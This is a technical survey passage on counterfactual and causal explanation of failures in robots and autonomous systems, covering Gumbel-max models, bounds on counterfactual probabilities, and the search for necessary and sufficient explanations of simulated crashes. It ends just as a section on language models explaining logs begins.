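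A counterfactual like this is called non-identifiable, which means that several causal models fit all the data one could collect by observing and experimenting, but give different answers. Pearl's three steps work in both buildings, but give opposite results because the function for door B is different, and someone has to supply that function.

The doors are a case of unrecorded state. Somebody could have gone to B and looked, and recording what they saw would have made the question easy. Chance is harder because if a parcel falls and bounces to the left, nobody can observe how it would have bounced had the robot held it differently. A causal model includes both kinds of hidden factor in U, so the same calculations apply to both.

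### Doors that are open 30 and 60 per cent of the time

When the two probabilities differ, they do narrow the answer. Suppose A is open on 30 per cent of mornings and B on 60 per cent, and A was shut today. A is shut on 70 out of 100 typical mornings, and we need to know on how many of those 70 mornings B is open.

| How the doors are related | B open, out of the 30 mornings with A open | B open, out of the 70 mornings with A shut | Chance that B would have been open |
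|---|---|---|---|
| B is open whenever A is | 30 | 30 | 30/70 = 0.43 |
| The doors are independent | 18 | 42 | 42/70 = 0.60 |
| The doors are never open together | 0 | 60 | 60/70 = 0.86 |

The chance could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86. At most 30 of B's 60 open mornings can fall on days when A is open, so at least 30 fall on days when A is shut, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit applies if all 60 fall on days when A is shut.

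The same reasoning gives a general formula. If p is the probability of the recorded outcome under the recorded action (here 0.7) and q is the probability of the outcome in question under the other action (here 0.6), then

max(0, (q − (1 − p)) / p) ≤ chance ≤ min(1, q / p)

With the fair coin, p and q are both 0.5, and the formula allows anything from 0 to 1.

A re-simulation samples a new morning for door B and gives 0.60, which is correct for today only if the doors are independent.

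In every row of the table, door B is open on 60 mornings out of 100. A company that only wants to know how its fleet would do on average if it always used door B can therefore ignore how the doors are related. The relation between the doors matters only for questions about a particular morning.

### Counterfactual stability

Getting a single answer requires another assumption. The most widely used is from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). They wanted to know whether particular hospital patients would have lived if a program had chosen their treatment, and they needed a rule for cases with more than two possible outcomes.

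Their condition, counterfactual stability, formalises the idea that the outcome should change only if there is a reason for it to. Each possible outcome has a ratio, which is its probability under the alternative action divided by its probability under the recorded one. If outcome i occurred and its ratio is at least as large as that of another outcome j, then j would not have occurred under the alternative action.

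Oberst and Sontag illustrate the need for such a condition with four outcomes, of which the second occurred:

| Outcome | Probability, recorded action | Probability, alternative action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (occurred) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

One way to produce outcomes with these probabilities is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into four segments whose lengths are the four probabilities, then draw a random point to determine the outcome. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 occurs when the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that stretch belongs to outcome 3, so the alternative would have led to outcome 3, even though it makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to outcome 4. No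 data can distinguish the two orders. Stability rules out outcomes 1 and 3, whose ratios are below 1, and leaves outcomes 2 and 4.

For the doors, stability gives exactly 0.43. The ratio for "open" is 0.6/0.3 = 2, and for "shut" it is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. When A is open, the outcome that occurred has the larger ratio, so B would have been open too. This is the first row of the table of mornings, in which B is open whenever A is. Oberst and Sontag prove that with two actions and two outcomes, stability always implies monotonicity, meaning that the action more likely to succeed does so in every case where the other one does.

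### The Gumbel-max model

With three or more outcomes, stability alone usually leaves several answers open, so Oberst and Sontag chose a specific causal model that satisfies it. The model relies on a known method of drawing random outcomes, the Gumbel-max trick:

1. For each possible outcome j, draw a random number uⱼ between 0 and 1 and convert it to gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ). Numbers produced in this way follow the standard Gumbel distribution.
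2. Add the logarithm of the outcome's probability, which gives the score log pⱼ + gⱼ.
3. The outcome with the highest score occurs.

Each outcome then occurs with exactly its own probability. To answer a counterfactual question, one keeps the gⱼ and replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action. Here are two mornings on which door A was shut:

| | Morning 1 | Morning 2 |
|---|---|---|
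| Random numbers g (open, shut) | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1, 1.0 |
| Scores for door A (open, shut) | −0.70, −0.16 | −1.10, 0.64 |
| Door A | shut | shut |
| Scores for door B (open, shut) | −0.01, −0.72 | −0.41, 0.08 |
| Door B | open | shut |

In a real episode nobody knows the gⱼ, so we have to infer them. The simplest way is to draw many sets of random numbers and keep only those that produce the recorded outcome. A faster method draws only matching sets. With either method, the share of matching sets in which the alternative action leads to a given outcome estimates the probability of that outcome.

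For two outcomes, one can calculate this share directly. Let D be the g for "open" minus the g for "shut". Door A is shut if D is below log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which happens with probability 0.7. Door B is open if D is above log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and D is below that value with probability 0.4. D therefore lies between the two values with probability 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the share is 0.3/0.7, again 0.43.

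Outcome i occurred, so its score was at least as high as j's. If the probability of i is then multiplied by at least as large a factor as the probability of j, i's score rises by at least as much as j's, or falls by no more. The model is therefore stable, because j can't overtake i.

### Finding the best alternative sequence

A robot usually takes many actions in a row, and changing one affects the situation in which it takes the next. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, by Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, uses the Gumbel-max model to find the action sequence with the highest expected total reward among those that differ from the recorded sequence in at most k actions. The limit keeps the explanation short and close to what happened.

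The method first uses the random numbers inferred at each recorded step t to calculate a counterfactual transition probability, P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a). This is the chance that the system would have moved to state s′ if it had been in state s and taken action a at that step. The researchers estimate it from 1,000 sets of random numbers per step.

It then works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s with c changes still allowed. At each step there are two options. One can keep the recorded action aₜ, which is worth

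R(s, aₜ) + Σₛ′ P̃ₜ(s′ | s, aₜ) · h(s′, r − 1, c)

or switch to another action a, which uses up a change and is worth

R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P̃ₜ(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

h is the larger of the two values, using the best available a for the second. The algorithm's running time is proportional to n²mTk, for n states, m actions and T steps, so it does not have to try every combination of changes.

Suppose the parcel robot attempted one delivery on a Friday and another on a Saturday, and failed both times after trying door A. Door B is open on 60 per cent of Fridays and 90 per cent of Saturdays, while A is open on 30 per cent of each. Under the Gumbel-max model, B would have been open on that Friday with a probability of 0.43 and on that Saturday with a probability of (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.86. If k is 1, changing Friday's door gives an expected 0.43 successful deliveries and changing Saturday's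 gives 0.86, so the algorithm chooses Saturday.

The result is generally a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, because the best change on Saturday may depend on how Friday would have turned out. The policy can therefore produce several explanations for the same record. In tests on an artificial problem with 20 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the number of distinct explanations rose rapidly with k when outcomes were very uncertain, so Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest keeping k low in such cases.

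They also applied the method to the records of 73 patients who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The states were five levels of severity, and the actions were 11 themes a therapist could choose for a session. For most patients, even the best three changes would have improved the total only slightly, but for 20 per cent the improvement was more than 3 per cent. For one patient with an expected improvement of 9.5 per cent, the method repeatedly suggested replacing sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the tenth session, when the patient had begun to get worse again. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial considered these suggestions sensible.

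Her opinion makes the suggestion plausible, but nobody can check whether this patient would have recovered faster. The transition probabilities also come from the same 73 patients. If therapists chose themes partly in response to things the severity score leaves out, these probabilities would be misleading under any causal model. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends crucially on the causal model they chose.

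### Why stability is an assumption

Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot test an assumption like stability. Stability gives the wrong answer every time in the building where exactly one door is open each day. Each door is open half the time, so all the ratios are 1, and stability implies that B would have been shut on every morning when A was shut, when in fact B would have been open.

Stability suits cases in which the same hidden factor, such as a slippery floor, makes both actions fail, but not cases in which the factor that makes one action fail helps the other succeed. Suppose a robot can pass a pedestrian on the left or on the right, and the pedestrian is about to step to one side without looking. If passing on the left led to a collision, passing on the right would probably have been safe.

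More than one model can satisfy stability, so someone who accepts it must still choose among them. In the example with four outcomes, a formula in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) implies that outcome 2 would have occurred again with probability 0.77 under the Gumbel-max model. Another model makes the recorded outcome recur as often as the outcome probabilities under the two actions permit. It also satisfies stability in this example, but under it outcome 2 would have been certain to occur again.

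Lorberbom and colleagues conclude that one may as well choose a causal model for its practical advantages, and they train models to give estimates with less random variation. This is reasonable for estimating how well a policy does on average, since all the candidate models give the same average. But those advantages are no reason to trust the chosen model's estimate for a single patient or delivery.

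The agreement on averages also makes a common test of counterfactual methods less informative. In this test, researchers answer the counterfactual question for many recorded episodes and compare the average with the true average performance of the alternative policy. The Gumbel-max model passes, but so would a model that assumed the opposite relation between the doors. For the 30 and 60 per cent doors, the Gumbel-max model gives 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6, and the opposite model gives 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.6.

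### Reporting a range

One can report the lowest and highest answers that any compatible causal model gives, instead of choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) does this for the same kind of planning problem that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied.

For the two doors, there are four kinds of morning: both doors open, only A, only B, or neither. A causal model assigns a frequency to each kind, and the range comes from trying all the frequencies that agree with the 30 and 60 per cent. In larger problems, a "kind of morning" must specify the result of every action in every state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 10⁴⁰ kinds, far too many to search. Lally and colleagues prove that the search is unnecessary, because short formulas, including the one given above for the doors, produce exactly the same limits.

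They worry that such ranges are often too wide to be useful, especially when uncertainty accumulates over many steps, so they add two assumptions by default, which users can remove. The first is stability, applied only to the recorded outcome. The second is counterfactual monotonicity, which differs from the monotonicity described earlier. Under this assumption, had another action been taken, the outcome that occurred would be at least as likely as it ordinarily is under that action, and any outcome that could have occurred but did not would be at most as likely as it ordinarily is.

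The second assumption corrects an oddity of the Gumbel-max model. In one example, a system could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting state, it would have moved to state 0 with a probability of 0.4 or to state 2 with a probability of 0.6. States 0 and 2 were equally likely from the actual starting state and neither occurred, so the observed move seems to give no reason to favour either. Yet the Gumbel-max model changes their probabilities to 0.35 and 0.65, while counterfactual monotonicity keeps them at 0.4 and 0.6.

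A range that depends on these two assumptions can be just as wrong as a single number. For the 30 and 60 per cent doors, the assumptions shrink the range from 0.43–0.86 to 0.43–0.60, which excludes the answer for a building where the doors are never open together. In the fair-coin building where exactly one door is open, they reduce the range from 0–1 to a single value of 0, although the true value is 1.

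Lally and colleagues compared policies based on their ranges with policies based on the Gumbel-max model, and scored each policy by its worst result under any causal model within the ranges. The policies proposed alternative actions for 100 recorded paths in each environment.

| Simulated environment | Average width of range, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Worst-case reward, range-based policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-max policy |
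|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fairly predictable | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, unpredictable | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

The range-based policies necessarily scored higher, because they maximise the quantity being compared. The size of the difference and the widths of the ranges are more informative. Where actions nearly always have the intended effect, the choice of causal model makes little difference. In the unpredictable grid, the ranges cover, on average, more than half of the interval from 0 to 1. There the range-based policy often repeated the recorded actions because no change was guaranteed to have helped. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes earned more than the range-based policy and sometimes much less.

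A wide range can still be enough to answer a practical question. Without any assumptions about how the doors are related, the chance that changing the door would have helped is between 0.43 and 0.86 for Friday's delivery and between 0.86 and 1 for Saturday's. So if only one delivery could be changed, Saturday's was at least as good a choice as Friday's, wherever the true chances fall within those ranges.

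### When the probabilities are estimates too

These calculations treat the probabilities as known, but in practice they are estimates from a limited number of trials. If door A might be open on 25 to 35 per cent of mornings, and B on 55 to 65 per cent, the range of 0.43–0.86 widens to 0.31–1. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives ranges that allow for both statistical and causal uncertainty. If the estimated intervals contain the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the counterfactual ranges contain the true answers with at least that confidence, as long as stability and counterfactual monotonicity hold.

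One of their tests separates the two sources of uncertainty. In the predictable grid, they estimated the probabilities from different amounts of data, then calculated the reward a better policy would have earned on 100 recorded paths. The better policy's true average reward is 333.

| Simulated paths used for the estimates | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
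| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| True probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More paths would move the limits towards those in the last row but no further. The remaining gap of 138 is due entirely to not knowing the causal model.

The same paper looks for the fewest changed actions that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen level under every compatible model. In one recorded episode, a robot on the grid ended up in a fire. With one change allowed, the best policy turned back towards the start at the second action, which avoided the fire in most counterfactual paths but never reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the best policy changed the action that had led into the fire, and over 60 per cent of the paths reached the goal. The number of changes an explanation needs therefore depends on whether the questioner is asking how the robot could have avoided the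 fire or how it could have reached the goal.

The Gumbel-max model often gave fewer changes, particularly in the predictable grid and the aircraft problem. Lally and colleagues call this an underestimate because fewer changes do not guarantee the result under every model. If the environment worked as the Gumbel-max model assumes, the smaller number would be correct. An operator who is told that "one different action would have been enough" should also be told that this holds only under one of the possible models.

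### Which uncertainty a better record removes

Some of the chance in an episode comes from the robot itself, since many policies choose their actions partly at random. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) has separate random terms for changes in the world, what the agents observe, how each agent updates its internal information, and which action it picks. The policy's own random draws differ from the rest because an engineer wrote the code that turns them into actions, and the computer can store them.

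Suppose a robot's policy makes it swerve with a probability of 0.7 in the recorded situation and 0.5 if the obstacle is further away. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot swerves if the number is below the relevant probability. In the recorded episode, the robot swerved. With the obstacle further away, it would still have swerved if the stored draw was 0.3, but not if it was 0.64. If nobody stored the draw, we know only that it was below 0.7, so the probability that the robot would still have swerved is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. This is a single number rather than a range because the code specifies how the same draw determines the action in both situations.

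The answer depends on the robot's code, so a replay has to choose actions by the same method the robot used. With more than two actions, a program that divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments can give different counterfactuals depending on the segments' order, as in the example with four outcomes. If the program uses the Gumbel-max trick to choose its actions, the Gumbel-max model describes it correctly. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies this model to programs that generate text, and cites work by Chatzi and colleagues in which the model changed the original text less than a segment-based method did.

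| Hidden factor | What one can know about it | Answer for the recorded episode |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's random draw, stored | The draw and the code that uses it | Certain |
| Policy's random draw, not stored | The code | A single probability |
| State of the world that a sensor could have recorded | Probabilities, or the state itself with a better record | A range, or certain if the state settles the outcome |
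| Chance in the world | Probabilities | A range |

Unrecorded state can do more harm than the table suggests if nobody realises it is missing. Oberst and Sontag showed this using a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, then learned a model and a new treatment policy from the remaining records of 1,000 patients. According to the model, about 10 per cent of the patients had died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of them, the new policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no variable for glucose, and it had learned that patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped. No choice between causal models for chance could have corrected its answer, but a doctor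 with the patient's full chart could have spotted the mistake.

If we know that a hidden state exists and how it tends to change, we can include it in the model and calculate a range for the counterfactual result. Haugh and Singal (2022) did this for breast cancer in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*. A patient's true condition changes over time, and the record contains only indirect signs of it.

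Storing the policy's random draws makes it possible to determine which door the parcel robot would have tried with a fuller battery, but not whether that door would have been open. A street, unlike a simulator, has no random number generator whose draws could be stored, so a range of possible outcomes remains.

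## Which factors caused a failure, and which change would have prevented it?

In a simulator, unlike on a street, an engineer can repeat a crash exactly and take things out of the scene to see which of them mattered. What to take out depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to study the crash needs to know how little of the scene is enough to produce it again. One who wants the car to get through needs to know what to remove. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, call these aims reproduction and avoidance, and define an explanation for each:

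- A **sufficient explanation** is a minimal set of scene elements that reproduces the crash when all the other elements are gone.
- A **necessary explanation** is a minimal set of elements whose removal from the full scene averts the crash.

Minimal means that no smaller part of the same set would do. A crash can have several explanations of each kind.

### When causes back each other up

In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles, and the car crashes into obstacle 6. The researchers then run the same controller on altered versions of the track:

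| Obstacles on the track | Does the original crash occur? |
|---|---|
| All | yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | yes |
| All except 3 | yes |
| All except 1 | yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | no |
| Only 1 and 3 | no |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Obstacles 1 and 3 form a necessary explanation.

The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the event would have happened without it. If only obstacle 3 is removed, the car still crashes because of obstacle 1, and vice versa, so neither obstacle passes this test. An investigator who removed one obstacle at a time would conclude that neither caused the crash, even though removing both prevents it.

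*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match alone would have started the fire, so removing just one arsonist would not have prevented it. Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of particular past events, handles such cases by considering sets of factors. In the paper's simplified version, a set is an actual cause if changing all of its factors while everything else stays the same changes the outcome, and changing only some of them would not. Each factor in the set then counts as part of a cause. A necessary explanation is an actual cause where the only change allowed is removing factors.

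An automatic search can also easily miss backup causes. Love and colleagues' search over behaviour trees tries pairs of changes only if no single change works. On this track, removing obstacle 6, which the car hit, is enough to prevent the collision. A search with that rule would therefore stop at single changes and never report obstacles 1 and 3. Yaacov and colleagues consider removing obstacle 6 uninteresting, and in their tests they keep the obstacle that the car hit in place so that the algorithm has to look for others.

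### Why one kind of explanation doesn't give the other

Working out the necessary explanations from the sufficient ones requires assuming that an extra obstacle can never prevent a crash. Under that assumption, averting the crash requires removing at least one obstacle from every sufficient set. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 does this, as does removing obstacle 5 alone.

Removing an obstacle can prevent a crash even if that obstacle is not part of any sufficient explanation of the crash. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the only sufficient explanation consists of obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Removing obstacle 0 prevents the crash, although 7, 8 and 9 are still on the track. The other obstacles must then lead the car onto a safer path, because the car crashes again if they are also removed and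 only 7, 8 and 9 remain.

A sufficient explanation therefore guarantees the crash only on an otherwise empty track. In their introduction, Yaacov and colleagues describe such a set as enough for a failure "even if all other elements are changed or removed", but their formal definition covers only removal. They recommend keeping a sufficient set and varying everything else to produce more examples of a rare failure. This is a good starting point, but an engineer has to run each new scene to see whether the car crashes.

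Both definitions also depend on what counts as the same crash. When Elimelech and colleagues removed one obstacle from a track, the car still crashed, but in a different way. They therefore classify crashes by the obstacle the car hits. Otherwise, a search for the cause of one crash could return the cause of another. They also exclude obstacles the car had not seen before it crashed, since those could not have influenced its steering.

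This classification creates a problem when the goal is to prevent failure. If removing two obstacles makes the car crash into a third one further along, the original crash has not occurred, so the two obstacles qualify as a necessary explanation even though the car still crashes. An engineer who wants the car to reach the end of the track has to check separately that it does.

### Searching by degree of responsibility

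With 18 removable obstacles there are 262,144 possible sets to remove, and each test takes a simulation run. To avoid trying them all, Yaacov and colleagues first estimate which obstacles matter most:

1. **Sample.** Remove a random selection of obstacles and run the simulation. Their main tests did this 50 times.
2. **Filter.** Keep the selections that averted the crash, and discard any that contains a smaller successful one.
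3. **Score.** Give each obstacle a degree of responsibility of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest remaining selection that includes it. An obstacle in none of them scores 0.
4. **Remove in order.** Take away the obstacle with the highest score, then the top two, then the top three, until the crash no longer occurs.
5. **Shrink.** Search within that group for the smallest part that is enough.

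Nashed and colleagues applied the same measure of responsibility to planners. In the track example, obstacles 1 and 3 each score 1/2, and obstacle 6 scores 1.

The estimate can be wrong. If the sample includes a run with obstacles 1, 3 and 4 removed but no run with only 1 and 3 removed, all three obstacles score 1/3, and obstacle 4 looks as important as 1 and 3. Such a mistake adds simulation runs but can't produce a false explanation, because the last two steps test each set by running the car.

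Yaacov and colleagues say that the algorithm always finds an explanation, on the reasonable assumption that removing every obstacle prevents the crash. This assumption is less certain in their own tests. If the obstacle that the car hit has to stay, and the car would hit it even on an otherwise empty track, removing other obstacles cannot prevent the crash.

The researchers tested the algorithm in LiteRacer, a simple simulator of a car on an obstructed track, and MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. Each simulator used its standard neural controller. The researchers produced 100 crashes on each of 12 LiteRacer tracks and three MetaDrive roads, with 15 to 19 obstacles. They compared the algorithm with an exhaustive search that tries the smallest sets first.

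The algorithm needed fewer runs on average in every setting, but the saving varied widely. On one long, wide LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it needed 60 runs instead of 264. On the curved MetaDrive road with 19 obstacles, it needed 324 instead of 340, so the 50 sampled runs saved only slightly more runs than they added.

Elimelech and colleagues tested an earlier version of the algorithm, which looks for sufficient explanations, on 32 crashes in LiteRacer. Sampling was worthwhile with 15 obstacles but not with six. With 15, an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs, while the guided search took 399, including 200 for sampling. With six, the exhaustive search took 64 runs and the guided search took 237. The guided search found sets of obstacles as small as those from the exhaustive search, with a median of three obstacles out of 15.

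Counting obstacles is a crude way to rank them. In the scene with obstacles 7, 8 and 9, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 or 9 averts the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1. In their work on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues shift obstacles instead of removing them and replace the score with 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest change to the scene, among those involving the obstacle, that averts the crash. From 200 samples, they estimate the following scores:

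| Obstacle | Responsibility by count | Responsibility by distance | In the sufficient explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | yes |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | yes |

A score of 0.90 corresponds to a change of about 0.11, and a score of 0.36 to a change of about 1.8. The three obstacles that are enough to cause the crash are also the ones that need to move least to prevent it. This isn't guaranteed, but it happened often enough in tests on both simulators that the new ranking consistently led to sufficient explanations in fewer runs than the old one.

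### Finding the smallest repair

A necessary explanation identifies which obstacles to change, but removing them may be more than is needed, since moving one slightly to the side might be enough. Yaacov and colleagues therefore use necessary explanations to narrow the search for the most similar scene without the crash. They use a third of the simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to randomly shift the obstacles in those explanations, leaving everything else in place.

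They compared this method with DeCaF and with random search, which shifts obstacles without such guidance and keeps the closest scene that avoids the crash. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) developed DeCaF in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* for systems modelled in Simulink, a widely used engineering simulator. DeCaF trains a model on runs that passed and runs that failed, and uses it to look for a passing input close to the failed one. The model learns only which inputs tend to go with which results, although the researchers call it causal. DeCaF tests whether a change actually prevents the failure by rerunning every candidate in the simulator before accepting it.

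In one DeCaF example, a car's engine exceeds its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute. Seven numbers describe how far the throttle is open over 50 seconds, and three describe the braking. DeCaF finds that changing two of the throttle values and one of the brake values would have kept the engine within its limit. It then derives a rule for staying within it, which includes keeping the throttle at or below 54.5 on a scale of 100 for the first seven seconds.

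An engineer should treat such a rule as a hypothesis to test. Ghazal and colleagues write that these rules guarantee correct behaviour, but their definition requires only that every repair DeCaF found satisfies the rule. Other inputs could satisfy it and still fail.

With a budget of 400 runs per crash, the method based on necessary explanations and random search both found a repair for every LiteRacer crash, while DeCaF missed some. Since random shifts always worked there, success on those tracks says little about the value of an explanation. On the MetaDrive roads, no method succeeded every time, but necessary explanations had the highest success rate in every setting. The difference was already large with 100 runs, as these results for 19 obstacles show:

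| Track | Method | Success with 100 runs | Distance with 400 runs | Minutes for 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, curved | Necessary explanations | 90% | 0.19 | 15 |
| | DeCaF | 70% | 0.21 | 21 |
| | Random search | 80% | 0.36 | 13 |
| MetaDrive, straight | Necessary explanations | 70% | 0.21 | 7 |
| | DeCaF | 25% | 0.39 | 8 |
| | Random search | 30% | 0.42 | 7 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | Necessary explanations | 80% | 0.13 | 12 |
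| | DeCaF | 45% | 0.22 | 15 |
| | Random search | 50% | 0.29 | 10 |
| LiteRacer, short, narrow and winding | Necessary explanations | 100% | 0.42 | 8 |
| | DeCaF | 100% | 0.67 | 15 |
| | Random search | 100% | 1.03 | 8 |

Distance measures how far the repaired scene is from the original, so lower is better. Necessary explanations led to the closest repairs in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. These averages cover only crashes that all three methods repaired, which makes the comparison fair but excludes many of the harder cases.

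Each success rate comes from 20 crashes, so a difference of five percentage points is one crash. On the curved road with 18 obstacles and 300 runs, random search was ahead by that much, 90 to 85 per cent. The advantage on the straight road is much too large to explain in this way.

Yaacov and colleagues describe the goal as a scene in which the car passes, but define success as avoiding the original failure, so some of the successes may be scenes in which the car crashed into something else. DeCaF was also used outside its original setting. It had ten numbers to adjust in the transmission example, while 19 obstacles have 38 coordinates.

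### What a black box leaves out

All these methods treat the controller as a black box, running it without looking inside, so an engineer can use them to analyse a network from a supplier who won't reveal how it works. But every explanation therefore names something on the track, such as "obstacles 1 and 3". If a competent driver could have steered round all the obstacles, the manufacturer needs to fix the controller, and such an explanation doesn't show whether the network failed to detect an obstacle or detected it and steered badly. For this reason, Ghazal and colleagues present DeCaF as a first-line tool and treat diagnosis of individual components as a separate task that requires access to the system. A behaviour tree gives that access, and so to some extent does a software agent's log, where an engineer can look for the step that went wrong.

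Looking only at the outcome also hides which of two possible causes produced it. Elimelech and colleagues retell a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern and Pearl's full theory identifies Suzy's throw as the cause by holding fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The causal model therefore needs a variable for whether each rock hit, placed between the throws and the bottle breaking.

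The model of the track has no such variables, only the obstacles and whether the crash occurred. Suppose the car swerved because of obstacle 1, and obstacle 3 would have made it swerve in the same way if obstacle 1 had been absent. Both get a responsibility of 1/2, as the two arsonists would. The recorded path and sensor readings might show which obstacle the car was reacting to, but the search uses the recording only to identify the crash and the obstacles the car had seen.

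### What the independence assumption costs

The model also assumes that one can remove or shift any obstacle without affecting the others. This is true of traffic cones but not of vehicles, because drivers react to each other. Suppose a lorry brakes, the car behind it swerves into the next lane, and a driverless car hits the swerving car. If an investigator removes the lorry from the simulation but leaves the swerving car on its recorded path, the crash still happens. The lorry then appears irrelevant, even though the other driver would have had no reason to swerve without it.

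A more detailed model could include an arrow from the lorry to the car behind it, but someone would again need to know how drivers react. Elimelech and colleagues list more complex causal models as future work, but warn that adding variables for the order of events would make explanations much harder to compute.

The shape of the track is also fixed, so it never appears in an explanation. Elimelech and colleagues defend this by arguing that a crash on a different track would be a different failure. But if the car crashed because a bend was too tight, the list of obstacles won't show that.

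### Learning from simulated failures

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) use thousands of simulated attempts to teach a robot what usually makes a task succeed. They use simulation because, after a real robot drops a cube, nobody can rerun that same attempt with the cube two centimetres to the left.

They represent this knowledge as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. For stacking one cube on another, the variables are the upper cube's sideways offset in two directions, the height from which the robot drops it, the colours of both cubes, and whether the upper cube stays on top. The simulation chose the offsets, heights and colours at random in 20,000 attempts. Because these choices were random, a link between an offset and a failure can't be due to a hidden factor that influenced both.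 The learning algorithm can still get the diagram wrong, and the researchers assume that the diagram is correct or that somebody has corrected it by hand.

After a failure, the robot searches for the closest conditions under which it predicts success. The method divides the values of each measured variable into intervals. Starting from the intervals of the failed attempt, it changes one variable at a time, then several together, until the network predicts success with a probability above a chosen threshold. The robot then explains the failure by the difference between the two sets of intervals. For example, it might report that it released the upper cube too high and too far to the right.

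In a second task, the robot dropped a ball into a plate, bowl or glass of varying size, and the network learned from 800,000 simulated attempts. The researchers then tested the models on real robots. For the cubes, two robots each made 180 attempts, five at each of 36 combinations of offset and height. The models were 70 per cent accurate for stacking and 72 per cent for dropping the ball. An explanation that is correct in simulation can therefore be wrong for a real robot.

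Like a re-simulation, the network estimates the effect of an intervention, in this case how likely a cube is to stay in place if it is dropped from a certain position. Cubes dropped there may usually stay even if this one would have fallen anyway, perhaps because the gripper twisted it slightly.

Some failures result from a mistake made several actions earlier. A robot building a tower may place the second cube slightly off centre, and the tower may collapse only when the robot adds the fourth. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), the same two researchers extend the network to include the positions from earlier actions, so it can trace the collapse to the second cube. If the network predicts a failure before the robot acts, the robot searches for the nearest state in which success is likely and corrects its action accordingly.

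When the robot carried out the suggested change, errors fell by 97 per cent for stacking one cube and by around 75 per cent for stacking three. These results test whether such changes tend to work, but the success of a corrected attempt can't prove that the original one would have failed.

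## Can a language model explain what the system did?

All the methods described so far need a control program, a simulator or a causal model, and someone who can run a search on it. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone can give it just a robot's log and ask in plain English why the robot stopped. The answer arrives within seconds and usually reads well.

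The value of a language model's explanation depends on the model's role in the decision. The model may be reading another system's log, or it may have made the decision itself, as in many software agents. In other cases, a search has already found the explanation and the model only has to put it into words. In the first two cases, the model's account starts as a post-hoc narrative, but people can often test it afterwards.

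### Reading another system's log

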